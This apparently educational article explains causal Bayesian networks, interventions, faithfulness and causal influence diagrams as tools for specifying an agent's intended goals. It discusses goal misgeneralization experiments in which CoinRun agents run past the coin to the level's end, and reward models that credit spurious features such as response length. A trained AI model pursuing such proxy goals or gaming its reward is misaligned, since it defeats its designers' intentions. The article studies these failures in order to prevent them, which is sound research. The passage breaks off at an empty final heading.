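# Causal Bayesian networks as specifications of what a learned agent should treat as a cause

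## Causal graphs, interventions and distribution shift

A causal Bayesian network is a model of cause and effect that consists of a diagram, whose arrows run from causes to their effects, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Epidemiologists, economists and biologists use such models to work out what an action would cause, as opposed to what usually accompanies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. It names two later books as especially influential, one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and one by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

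In artificial intelligence, the same diagrams can specify what a learned agent should respond to. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted towards behaviour that earned more reward. During training, reward tends to coincide with many features of the environment, and the designer cares about only some of them. The designer can draw an intended graph, in which only the features they care about have arrows into the reward. The data-generating graph represents the process that actually produced the training data, including the feedback. If conditions in use differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift, the agent may or may not behave as the intended graph requires.

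### A game level drawn as a graph

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing how trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching the coin ends the level and is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on this layout and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the same outcome.

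A stripped-down version of the game needs four variables, each either true (1) or false (0):

- L: the coin is at the end of the level.
- E: the agent reaches the end.
- K: the agent touches the coin.
- R: the agent gets the reward.

Arrows run from L to K and from E to K, because touching the coin depends both on where the coin is and on where the agent goes. A single arrow runs from K to R. Nothing else points into R, since the game pays for touching the coin and for nothing else. There is also an arrow from L to E if the agent takes the coin's position into account when it picks a route; for an agent that always runs right, that arrow is absent. Suppose that the coin is at the end in 99% of the training levels. (Langosco and colleagues put it there in all of them. Leaving 1% of exceptions means that "what happens when the coin is elsewhere" at least has a value in the training data.)

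The general definition, as Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, state it, starts from a directed acyclic graph: a set of variables joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. A Bayesian network is such a graph together with a joint distribution that splits into one factor per variable:

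$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

Here pa_i stands for the values of the parents of variable i. For the game this gives

$$P(L,E,K,R)=P(L)\,P(E\mid L)\,P(K\mid L,E)\,P(R\mid K)$$

P(L = 1) is 0.99, and R copies K. The table for K has four rows. If the coin is at the end, the agent touches it exactly when it reaches the end. If the coin is elsewhere, an agent that reaches the end has missed it, because touching it would have ended the level early, and an agent that stops short may or may not have touched it. The agent determines the table for E.

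Four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, so an arbitrary joint distribution over them needs 15 numbers. The factorised distribution needs only nine because some arrows are missing from the graph. For example, there is no arrow from E to R, so once K is known, learning that the agent reached the end gives no further information about the reward.

An arrow in a graph is causal because it implies a prediction about experiments. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) state this prediction in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*. If there is an arrow from X to Y and every other variable in the graph is held fixed, then forcing X to vary will make Y vary, but forcing Y to vary will not change X.

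### Seeing and doing

A plain Bayesian network only has to reproduce the joint distribution. A causal one also has to give the right distribution after every intervention. An intervention replaces the mechanism that sets one variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. When it fixes X at a value x, the notation is do(X = x), and the truncated factorisation gives the result. Strike out the factor for X, write x wherever X occurs as a parent, and multiply what is left:

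$$P(v \mid do(X=x))=\prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

This formula holds for every combination of values in which X equals x; all other combinations get probability zero. The formula is based on modularity. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) describes each factor as a model of a separate causal module, and an intervention as breaking only its target's module.

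In the game, the agent has touched the coin in every level where R = 1, so P(K = 1 | R = 1) = 1. Suppose a programmer edits the score so that every level gives a reward, which is the intervention do(R = 1). This removes the factor P(R | K) but leaves the factors for L, E and K unchanged, so the agent touches the coin exactly as often as before. The reward is therefore strong evidence that the agent touched the coin, but not a cause of its doing so.

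The gap between seeing and doing can even reverse the sign of a relationship. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference*, work through a case with three variables: the initial severity of a headache (Z), the dose of aspirin a person takes (T) and how long the headache lasts (Y). People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches last longer. The duration is Z^b / T^c times some random noise, so c measures how well aspirin works. In their simulated data, with c = 1, larger doses go with longer headaches, although within any group of similar severity larger doses go with shorter ones. Someone who merely learns the dose should predict a longer headache from a bigger dose. Someone who sets the dose needs

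$$P(z,y \mid do(T=t))=P(z)\,P(y\mid t,z)$$

in which severity keeps its distribution in the whole population, and not the one it has among people who chose dose t for themselves. The expected duration then comes out proportional to t^(−c), so with c = 1 a doubled dose halves the expected headache. When P(y | t) and P(y | do(T = t)) differ in this way, statisticians call the effect of T on Y confounded. A randomised trial gets at the second quantity directly, because a coin flip replaces the patient's own choice of dose.

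All of this assumes a clean intervention, for which *Causal discovery and inference* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2016) lists two conditions. The manipulation must set the variable as planned, and it must directly affect only that variable (no "fat hand"). A level editor that moved the coin and also changed the background colour would fail the second condition, and the result would not show which change the agent had reacted to.

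Researchers disagree about whether the do-notation is necessary. Pearl holds that probability needs an extra operator to express causal questions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that probability theory is enough if one writes down two ordinary Bayesian networks, one for the world as observed and one for the world as altered, and says which tables they share. On their view, the word "causal" adds no mathematics to "Bayesian network" but indicates that whoever drew the graph intends readers to apply the intervention rule to it and trust the answer. They regard the disagreement as mostly one of terminology. That seems right, since neither camp thinks that data from the unaltered world can show by themselves which tables would stay the same after an alteration. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), who compare graphs with two other frameworks in *Causal Inference*, likewise start from the need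 for additional assumptions.

### One distribution, several graphs

A two-variable example shows why. Suppose a kitchen is smoky on 10% of evenings, and its alarm sounds on 90% of smoky evenings and 10% of clear ones. Smoke and alarm then occur together on 9% of evenings, smoke alone on 1%, alarm alone on 9%, and neither on 81%.

The natural graph has an arrow from smoke to alarm, with the factors P(smoke) = 0.1 and the two alarm rates above. A graph with the arrow reversed produces the same four percentages if the alarm has no parents and a probability of 0.18, and smoke has a probability of 0.5 when the alarm sounds and about 0.012 when it does not. A record of a million evenings would fit both graphs equally well, but the results of pressing the alarm's test button would not.

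| Quantity | Smoke → alarm | Alarm → smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of smoke on evenings when the alarm sounds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of smoke after do(alarm = on) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the alarm on smoky evenings | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance of the alarm after do(smoke = present) | 0.90 | 0.18 |

Graphs that imply the same independences among their variables are Markov equivalent and form a Markov equivalence class. The aspirin graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it implies no independences, and each of the six ways to orient its arrows without a loop fits any data set that the original fits. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that even with infinite data, no test on the observed distribution can single out one member of the class. A more general result is the causal hierarchy theorem, which comes from the framework of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) in *On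 Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. In Richens and Everitt's summary, it means that complete knowledge of the associations among variables is almost always insufficient for answering every question about interventions.

Observational data can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, though. Suppose the agent ignores the coin, so that there is no arrow between the coin's location (L) and whether the agent reaches the end (E), and both point into whether it touches the coin (K). L and E are independent across all levels, but dependent among the levels where the agent failed to touch the coin, because if it reached the end and still missed, the coin must have been somewhere else. No other graph over L, E and K produces exactly this pattern, so someone who found it could orient both arrows from observational data and one further assumption.

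That assumption, faithfulness, is that variables are statistically independent only where the structure of the graph makes them so. Without it, an observed independence would not be evidence for a missing arrow, because another path might cancel the arrow's effect. Suppose exercise raises appetite, which raises weight, but exercise also lowers weight directly by exactly the same amount. Exercise and weight would then be uncorrelated despite two causal routes between them. Spirtes and Zhang give several reasons to discount such cases. One is that the simpler graph, which omits the arrow, explains the independence by its structure rather than by coincidence. Another is that exact cancellation has probability zero under any smooth prior over effect strengths.

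As *Comparing Causal Bayesian Networks Estimated from Data* puts it, faithfulness is what ties the structure of the process to the statistics of the data, and the three most widely used algorithms for recovering graphs from data all rely on it. Some newer methods get by with weaker versions. Others use assumptions of a different kind, about the form of the mechanisms. If the effect is a suitable function of its cause plus independent noise, for example, the noise will usually look independent in the true direction only. (Linear relations with Gaussian noise are an exception, and there both directions fit.)

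Faithfulness can also fail without cancellation. A variable that never varies cannot correlate with anything, even if the graph has arrows leaving it. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), labels the coin game "unfaithful" because the coin's position affects the reward, but a training set that always puts the coin in one place cannot show this effect. The prior-probability argument gives little reassurance here, because a person designed the levels rather than drawing their parameters at random.

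### Shift as a changed mechanism

The interventions so far have been hard interventions, which set a variable to a constant. A soft intervention replaces the variable's probability table and may give the variable new parents, as long as this creates no loop. In the coin game, do(L = 0) is a hard intervention that ensures the coin is never at the end. Lowering P(L = 1) from 0.99 to 0.5 is a soft intervention. Putting the coin at the end only in difficult levels is also soft, and it adds difficulty as a parent of L.

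Soft interventions have a drawback for anyone who does not yet know the graph. Making smoke depend on the alarm is impossible if smoke already causes the alarm, since the new arrow would close a loop, so whoever describes the intervention has tacitly assumed a direction. Richens and Everitt therefore work with local interventions, which apply a function to the variable's own value without reference to any other variable in the graph. Moving an object ten pixels to the left is a local intervention. So is flipping a yes-or-no variable, and a hard intervention is the special case in which the function is constant. One can also mix them, applying each with some probability. If an editor flips L with probability q, the coin ends up at the end with probability

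$$0.99(1-q)+0.01q = 0.99-0.98q$$

and q = 1/2 yields levels in which the coin is equally likely to be at the end or elsewhere.

Moving an agent from training to use can be treated as an intervention. The distribution of the coin's position, P(L), changes, while the tables for K and R stay the same. If the agent has stopped learning, its table P(E | L) also stays the same. Conversely, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) treats a causal assumption as a postulate about how a model behaves under one type of distribution shift, the type that follows an intervention.

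The practical advantage of a causal graph is that fewer of its numbers may need to change when the distribution shifts. If a careless new cook in the kitchen example raises the share of smoky evenings from 10% to 50%, only one number changes in the graph with the arrow from smoke to alarm. In the reversed graph, every number changes: the alarm's overall rate goes from 0.18 to 0.5, the chance of smoke given an alarm from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of smoke given silence from about 0.012 to 0.1. Both graphs described the old evenings perfectly, but only the first has parts that stay useful with the new cook. Carey and colleagues state the general hope as two assumptions, that the process behind the data consists of independent mechanisms and that a typical shift alters only a few of them. These assumptions are empirical rather than proven, and some shifts, such as a change in which cases get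 into the sample, do not fit them naturally.

### Adding an agent to the graph

In the game's graph, nature and the programmers fix every table except the one for E, which the agent chooses. Causal influence diagrams mark this difference. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such a diagram as a directed acyclic graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities or ordinary variables of the environment, often called chance nodes. Utility nodes have no arrows out of them. An arrow into a decision is an information link, and marks something that the agent can observe when it chooses. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and information links as dotted lines.

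For the coin game, we assume the agent is competent enough to reach the end whenever it tries, so that E can count as its decision. E becomes a square and R becomes a diamond, while L and K remain round. A dotted line runs from L to E because the screen shows where the coin is. Solid arrows still run from L to K, from E to K and from K to R.

The diagram leaves the table for E blank. A policy, written π(E | L), fills it in, which makes the diagram an ordinary causal Bayesian network to which the intervention rule applies. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility. "Always run to the end" and "go where the coin is" are both policies. They agree on the row for L = 1 and differ on the row for L = 0, which comes up in one training level out of a hundred.

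The notation also covers longer tasks. Everitt, Kumar and their co-authors draw standard reinforcement learning as a repeating pattern in which each state has an arrow to its reward, a dotted line to the action taken there, and an arrow to the next state, which also depends on that action. They caution that a deployed agent may receive no reward signal after training, so the utility shown by the diamonds is "a kind of fiction". The diagram is still useful if treating the system as though it pursued that utility predicts what it does.

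A structural causal model extends a causal Bayesian network by replacing each probability table with a deterministic function of the variable's parents and a noise term, so that all the randomness comes from the noise. This extra detail makes it possible to answer counterfactual questions about a single case, such as whether an agent that missed the coin in one level would have touched it if the coin had been at the end.

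## Writing the intended causes as a graph

The diagram of the coin game becomes a specification when the designer replaces the game's reward with their own utility, U, and draws arrows into U only from the features that should count. Here the only such arrow comes from K (the agent touches the coin). An arrow can only be missing between variables that appear in the graph, so the designer also has to include the correlates E (the agent reaches the end) and perhaps B (the background colour of the level). If the designer doesn't think to include B, the graph doesn't specify whether the background colour should count.

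The graph has no arrow from E to U, so reaching the end does not affect U once K is fixed. This rules out an agent that runs past the coin. Reaching the end can still matter as a means to K, because E has an arrow into K and the coin is usually at the end.

The specification ends with a list of interventions that should or should not change the agent's behaviour. For example, moving the coin should change the agent's route, but repainting the background should not. The list needs limits, because even an agent with exactly the intended goal cannot adjust its route to the coin's position if someone hides the coin from the screen.

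### Three graphs of one system

The intended graph is easy to confuse with the data-generating graph or with the agent's causal model, the one that best accounts for the agent's choices. In CoinRun the intended and data-generating graphs agree, but the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained behaved as though the arrow into U came from E rather than K.

The feedback used to train chatbots often departs from the intended graph. Developers commonly train a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score outputs, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a causal diagram in which a spurious factor, such as response length, has a separate path to the label recording which response a person preferred. A reward model that predicts those labels accurately will give credit for length, which the intended graph does not allow.

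Who judges the responses can also matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw a graph in which the user's background affects both the prompt and the reward the user privately assigns to each response. Their example is medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. The recorded preferences then overstate how much a lay reader would like jargon.

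The designer may also want an arrow that is absent from the feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that answers questions using measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers also want true answers about sunshine, but they have no measurement of it, so the training objective cannot depend on sunshine directly. The paper uses separate diagrams for the real environment and for the agent's beliefs about it, and assumes that both contain the same variables, which may not hold for a real network.

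The remedy depends on which graph is wrong. If the labels favour length, the developer has to change the labels or correct for the bias. If the reward is right but the agent has learned to pursue something correlated with it, better labels will not help, but more varied training might. The agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* became robust to the coin's position once the training levels varied that position more widely.

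### Believing, responding and valuing

"The agent treats X as a cause" is ambiguous too. It can mean that the agent believes X affects Y, so that its predictions change when someone intervenes on X. It can mean that the agent's choices respond to X. Or it can mean that the agent values X, in the sense that X has an arrow into the utility that best explains its choices. These can come apart, as four imaginary CoinRun agents show:

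| Agent | Believes touching the coin brings the reward | Responds to the coin's position | Values touching the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin and can see it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants to reach the end, and predicts the game's reward correctly | Yes | No | No |
| Wants the coin but cannot see where it is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wants to complete levels, and knows that touching the coin completes them | Yes | Yes | Only as a means |

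The agent that aims to reach the end models the game accurately but has the wrong goal. The agent that cannot see the coin has the right goal, but it also runs to the end every time because 99% of coins are there. The agent that aims to complete levels will pass any test in which the coin moves. It would fail only if a programmer changed the rules so that touching the coin no longer completed the level.

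Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test that comes close to the "values" sense. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway she would not bother. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would not remove his reason for lighting the fire, so he did not intend that part. In simplified form, the condition for a policy π and a set of outcomes Y is that some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

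$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where the right-hand side is the expected utility of π̂ when the outcomes in Y take the values they would have had under π. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the inequality, which keeps side effects out. The expectations come from the agent's own causal model, so intention depends on belief.

Since an agent's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and changes policy only when it strictly gains. When they applied the behavioural test to CoinRun, the standard agent kept heading for the end of the level even with the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its choices. An agent trained on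 varied coin positions no longer headed for the end in that situation, which counts as intending to get the coin.

This test does not separate ends from means. Under this definition, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to acquire the beans, and the agent whose only goal is to complete levels also intends to touch the coin. A designer who cares about the difference has to break the causal link between the means and the suspected end.

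### Two conditions on the learned reward

Sensitivity and invariance turn the arrows into tests. The learned reward must change under an intervention on an intended cause with the correlates held fixed, and it must not change under an intervention on a correlate with the intended causes held fixed. Let r̂ be the learned reward in the coin game. For sensitivity,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid do(K=1,E=e)]>\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid do(K=0,E=e)]\quad\text{for } e=0,1$$

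and for invariance,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid do(K=k,E=1)]=\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid do(K=k,E=0)]\quad\text{for } k=0,1.$$

*CoinRun* (2023) writes the two competing goals as reward functions, "get the coin" and "go to the right", which are equivalent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Listing the four combinations of K and E shows why:

| Touches the coin | Reaches the end | "Get the coin" | "Go to the right" | Possible when the coin is at the end |
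|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | No |
| No | No | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both conditions compare a row that occurs in ordinary levels with one that does not. To run the test, a programmer has to place the coin partway through a level, then score one run that stops at the coin and another that misses it and reaches the end.

The policy should meet similar conditions. The agent's chance of going to the end should differ between do(L = 1) and do(L = 0), where L records whether the coin is at the end. For a given coin position, that chance should be the same under do(B = b) for every background colour b.

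A reward that is always zero satisfies invariance perfectly, so invariance is of little use without sensitivity. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains a reward model for both. In some training pairs, the answers differ mainly in one attribute that should matter, and the better answer is marked. Other pairs are labeled "tie" because their differences should not count. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) states the invariance condition for features such as length and style.

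For text, "must not change" can apply to the substance and tone of a response rather than its exact words. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference affects what a correct response requires. Where it does not, they ask for the same recommendations, assumptions and tone in both responses, but allow the wording to differ, for example in names and pronouns.

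They also point out that reward models usually learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every score under one prompt would leave the training objective unchanged, so a gap between scores under two different prompts may mean nothing. They therefore take the response to the prompt about a man, swap the gendered words, and score it under the prompt about a woman, alongside the model's own response to that prompt. Both responses are then scored under the same prompt, so any remaining gap comes from the responses.

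### Counterfactual invariance

A general definition of invariance comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let f be a predictor with input X, and let Z be an attribute that should not influence its predictions. Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. Then f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

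$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$$

for all values z and z', except in cases with probability zero.

This is stricter than the invariance condition for the coin, because everything that Z affects may change along with Z. In a level with the coin at the end, an agent that does not reach the end does not touch the coin either. A reward counterfactually invariant to E could therefore not be given for touching the coin. The definition suits attributes that should not matter by any route, such as the background colour. A correlate that is also a means to the intended cause needs the weaker condition, with K fixed. Veitch and his co-authors acknowledge a similar drawback in their setting. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful, but a predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail.

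Testing the definition directly requires counterfactual inputs, which are often unavailable. For example, *Beyond Reward Hacking* notes that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterfactual of length 50. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a statistical pattern, or signature, that every invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The signature depends on whether the features cause the label or vice versa.

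Predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review gets is a case in which the features cause the label, since people read the text and then vote. Suppose sentiment (Z) and votes (Y) have a common cause: people who review books are more upbeat, say, and people who buy books vote more freely. An invariant predictor can use only W, the part of the text that sentiment does not affect. The route between W and Z is

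$$W\rightarrow Y\leftarrow \text{common cause}\rightarrow Z$$

Two arrows meet at Y, as they did at K for the agent that ignored the coin. W and Z are therefore independent across all the data but can become dependent among reviews with the same number of votes. The signature is that predictions are independent of Z.

Predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review runs in the other direction. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. With Z as the film's genre, the route is now

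$$W\leftarrow Y\leftarrow \text{common cause}\rightarrow Z$$

W carries information about the rating Y, and Y carries information about the genre Z, so W and Z are associated. This association disappears among reviews with the same rating, so the signature is that predictions are independent of Z given Y. The same signature can apply when the text causes the label, if the association between Y and Z is purely spurious and comes from sample selection.

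Suppose 70% of the comedies in a sample and 30% of the horror films have good ratings, and a predictor predicts every rating correctly without regard to genre. It will predict "good" for 70% of the comedies and 30% of the horror films. Among films with the same rating, its predictions do not depend on genre, as intended. To make the overall rates equal, a developer would have to make the predictor get some ratings wrong.

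Veitch and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on Amazon clothing reviews. They attached meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and" so that the suffix correlated with the review score, trained models with a penalty for violating one signature or the other, and then swapped the suffixes. With the penalty that matched the causal direction, the swap changed 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the other penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and achieving good invariance reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the models predicted whether a product was in the clothing category, and the mismatched penalty made them more sensitive to swapped adjectives than having no penalty did.

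A predictor can have the right independence signature without being invariant to Z. Suppose a hidden detail is present in half of all texts, whatever the value of Z, and a predictor copies Z when the detail is present and reverses it otherwise. Its output is independent of Z, yet changing Z always changes the output. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independences sets a lower limit on how often a yes-or-no prediction stays the same when Z changes. They also show that in almost all models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those whose inputs Z does not affect, so if Z affects every input, only constant predictors are invariant. These findings are consistent with the Amazon results, where the matching penalty helped, but they mean that a developer still needs to edit actual inputs to find out whether a predictor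 is invariant.

### What an optimal policy may respond to

Before training, a designer can also use a causal influence diagram to see which variables the best policies will have reason to respond to. Everitt and colleagues say that a policy responds to a variable X if, for some setting of the noise terms, some intervention on X would change the decision while those terms stay fixed. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

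Their graphical criterion has two steps. First, delete every information link that cannot help. The link from an observation W to the decision D goes if

$$W\perp U_D\mid (\mathrm{Pa}_D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{W\}$$

that is, if W gives no further information about the utilities that D can affect once D and the other observations are known. Second, look for a route along the arrows from X to D in what is left. The diagram allows a response incentive on X if and only if such a route exists.

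In the coin game, the criterion keeps the location L's link because L affects the reward through K even when the decision E is known. It removes the link for the background colour, which can affect the reward only through the decision. This matches the intended graph. An optimal policy may need to respond to the coin's position but never needs to respond to the background.

A graph "allows" an incentive if some set of probability tables produces it. If the coin is at the end in 99% of levels, every optimal policy responds to the coin's position, assuming that an agent that stops short of the end has some chance of touching a coin placed elsewhere. If the coin is at the end in all levels, always running to the end is also optimal, so the incentive disappears even though the graph has the same arrows.

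*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the criterion with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number is relevant, so it can have a response incentive. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper cannot, because they are irrelevant, although the lecturer knows them. Student illness cannot either, because although it is relevant, nobody knows in advance which students will fall ill.

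The agent need not observe the variable. Everitt and his co-authors consider a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and gender affects neither. The best predictor uses the school, so it responds to race without observing it. If the designer's intended graph excludes race, the designer can use the diagram to find a possible repair, such as withholding the high school from the predictor.

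The predictor has no incentive to respond to gender, but it might do so anyway. The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, and training may find a different one. The criterion also gives no measure of how strong an incentive is, and it requires a correct diagram. Everitt and his co-authors think that the second problem is less severe for designed systems, because many of the arrows follow from the designer's own choices. (A companion criterion covers incentives to influence a variable, including the feedback.)

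### Learning the graph from people

Drawing the intended graph by hand is feasible for a platform game but much less so for human preferences. One proposal for preventing goal misgeneralization is to learn a causal model of the preferences. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal after a distribution shift. The proposal relies on causal representation learning, a family of methods for finding high-level causal variables in low-level data such as pixels. The agent could ask for demonstrations in situations designed to separate correlated features, stay uncertain about the graph in the meantime, and reuse what it learned in any new environment with the same mechanisms. Ordinary deep learning would handle everything except the preferences. The first experiments would use simple grid worlds in which only the preferences are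 hidden.

The proposal acknowledges several problems. Finding causal structure is hard even when the variables are known, and this method has to find the variables too. Existing methods perform worse than ordinary deep learning on standard tasks and may require too many resources. The work might also advance AI capabilities more than safety. The most serious problem is that an agent that has learned what people want may not pursue it. In terms of the three senses above, the method targets what the agent believes, while goal misgeneralization is a failure in what it values.

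A method that learns the graph still needs varied data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that predicting preferences for new texts requires, among other assumptions, that every combination of the relevant features can occur in the data. If professional topics always come with a formal tone, those records can't be used to determine whether people liked the topic or the tone.

### Compared with a plain reward function

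A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and the function "1 if K = 1, otherwise 0" leaves out E. The graph would add nothing if the developer could install this function in the agent, but training supplies only the function's values at the outcomes that occur. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" are ambiguous when the coin is always at the end. With a graph, the developer can record that E is a correlate and that moving the coin is the intervention that would expose an agent pursuing E. The graph also includes the arrow from E to K, so it can represent reaching the end as a means, which the reward function can't do because it contains no information about how outcomes come about.

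Arrows alone don't show whether a cause raises or lowers the reward, or by how much. An arrow from K to U could mean that touching the coin is rewarded or that it is penalized, and it doesn't specify how many seconds of delay a coin is worth. Arrows also can't show how causes combine. In an example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the best length for a response depends on the task, since summaries should be more concise than creative writing. Both the task and the concision have arrows into the reward, but only a formula or a table can show how the ideal length changes between tasks. A full causal Bayesian network includes this information because its table for U is a reward function whose only inputs are the intended causes.

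## When training cannot separate a cause from its correlate

Training can favour touching the coin (K) over reaching the end (E) only through levels in which the two differ. If the coin is at the end of every level, K, E and the reward R have the same value in every run.

Suppose someone uses these data to ask whether K affects R once E is known. In every run with E = 1, both K and R equal 1, and in every run with E = 0, both equal 0. For the combinations that occur, therefore,

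$$P(R\mid K,E)=P(R\mid E)$$

which means that R is independent of K given E, even though K is the only cause of R. This violates faithfulness. The same calculation makes R independent of E given K, so a graph with an arrow from E to R fits the data as well as the true graph does. More levels do not help, because they only add copies of the same two rows.

If the coin is moved in 1% of the training levels, some runs reach the end without touching the coin or earning the reward. The independence disappears, and an analyst could find the right arrow, but an agent in training has much less reason to. Always running to the end earns an average of 0.99 per level, only 0.01 less than the 1 earned by fetching the coin wherever it is. In use, with 90% of the coins displaced, fetching the coin still earns 1, but running to the end earns 0.10, a difference of 0.90.

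### From unfaithful data to the wrong goal

Carey and colleagues use the case with no displaced coins to explain goal misgeneralization. The training distribution is unfaithful, and it is a standard result that the causal graph cannot be recovered from such data. They also rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt. If an agent knows which intervention has changed its environment and chooses optimally after any mixture of local interventions, an observer could work out the environment's causal Bayesian network from the agent's choices alone. An agent that adapted this well would therefore have learned a graph that cannot be recovered from its training data, so Carey and colleagues conclude that generalization is impossible.

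Two imaginary games illustrate the same point without the theorem. One rewards touching the coin and the other rewards reaching the end, and in both, touching the coin ends the level. If the coin is always at the end during training, the games produce identical training data, so a training method cannot treat them differently. After training, 90% of the coins are moved away from the end. The agent goes for a moved coin with probability p and otherwise goes to the end. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.9p in the game that rewards touching the coin and 0.1 + 0.9(1 − p) in the other. These add up to 1.1 whatever p is, so the agent averages at most 0.55 in at least one of the games.

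"Impossible" here means that no training method can succeed in both games. A method might still succeed in the game the designer has in mind, for instance if the network happens to learn to detect coins more easily than walls. The argument also doesn't cover the case where the coin is displaced in 1% of levels. The data are then enough to identify the graph, but the agent may still learn the wrong goal because getting those few levels right adds so little reward.

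### Experiments with displaced coins

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels and varied the share of levels in which the coin was in a random place instead of at the end. They then randomized the coin's position in every test level and counted how often the agent missed the coin and went on to the end. Agents did this far less often when just 2% of their training levels had random coins than when none did, and larger shares reduced it further. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a displaced coin got the visible coin more often than that, so they had not ignored it altogether.

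"Reaching the end" covered more than one correlate. The training algorithm has a component that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and past the spot with the highest estimate in all 114 runs that got that far. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the component that chose actions had learned to move right.

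In a maze version of the experiment, the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, so a little variation in the cheese's position was not enough to separate the cheese from the corner.

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that failed in testing even though nobody had rearranged its environment. The agent moves around a grid world, earning a point for each apple and losing one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. Later on, the agent has often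 destroyed all the monsters, and shields are useless. The agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields anyway and gathered fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as a random agent would once the monsters were gone.

The agent's own success caused the distribution shift in that case. The short episodes contained evidence against valuing shields, since the agent sometimes got a reward for an apple and never got one for a shield. But as with the 1% of displaced coins, ignoring that evidence reduced the agent's reward very little.

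### Which correlate the agent picks

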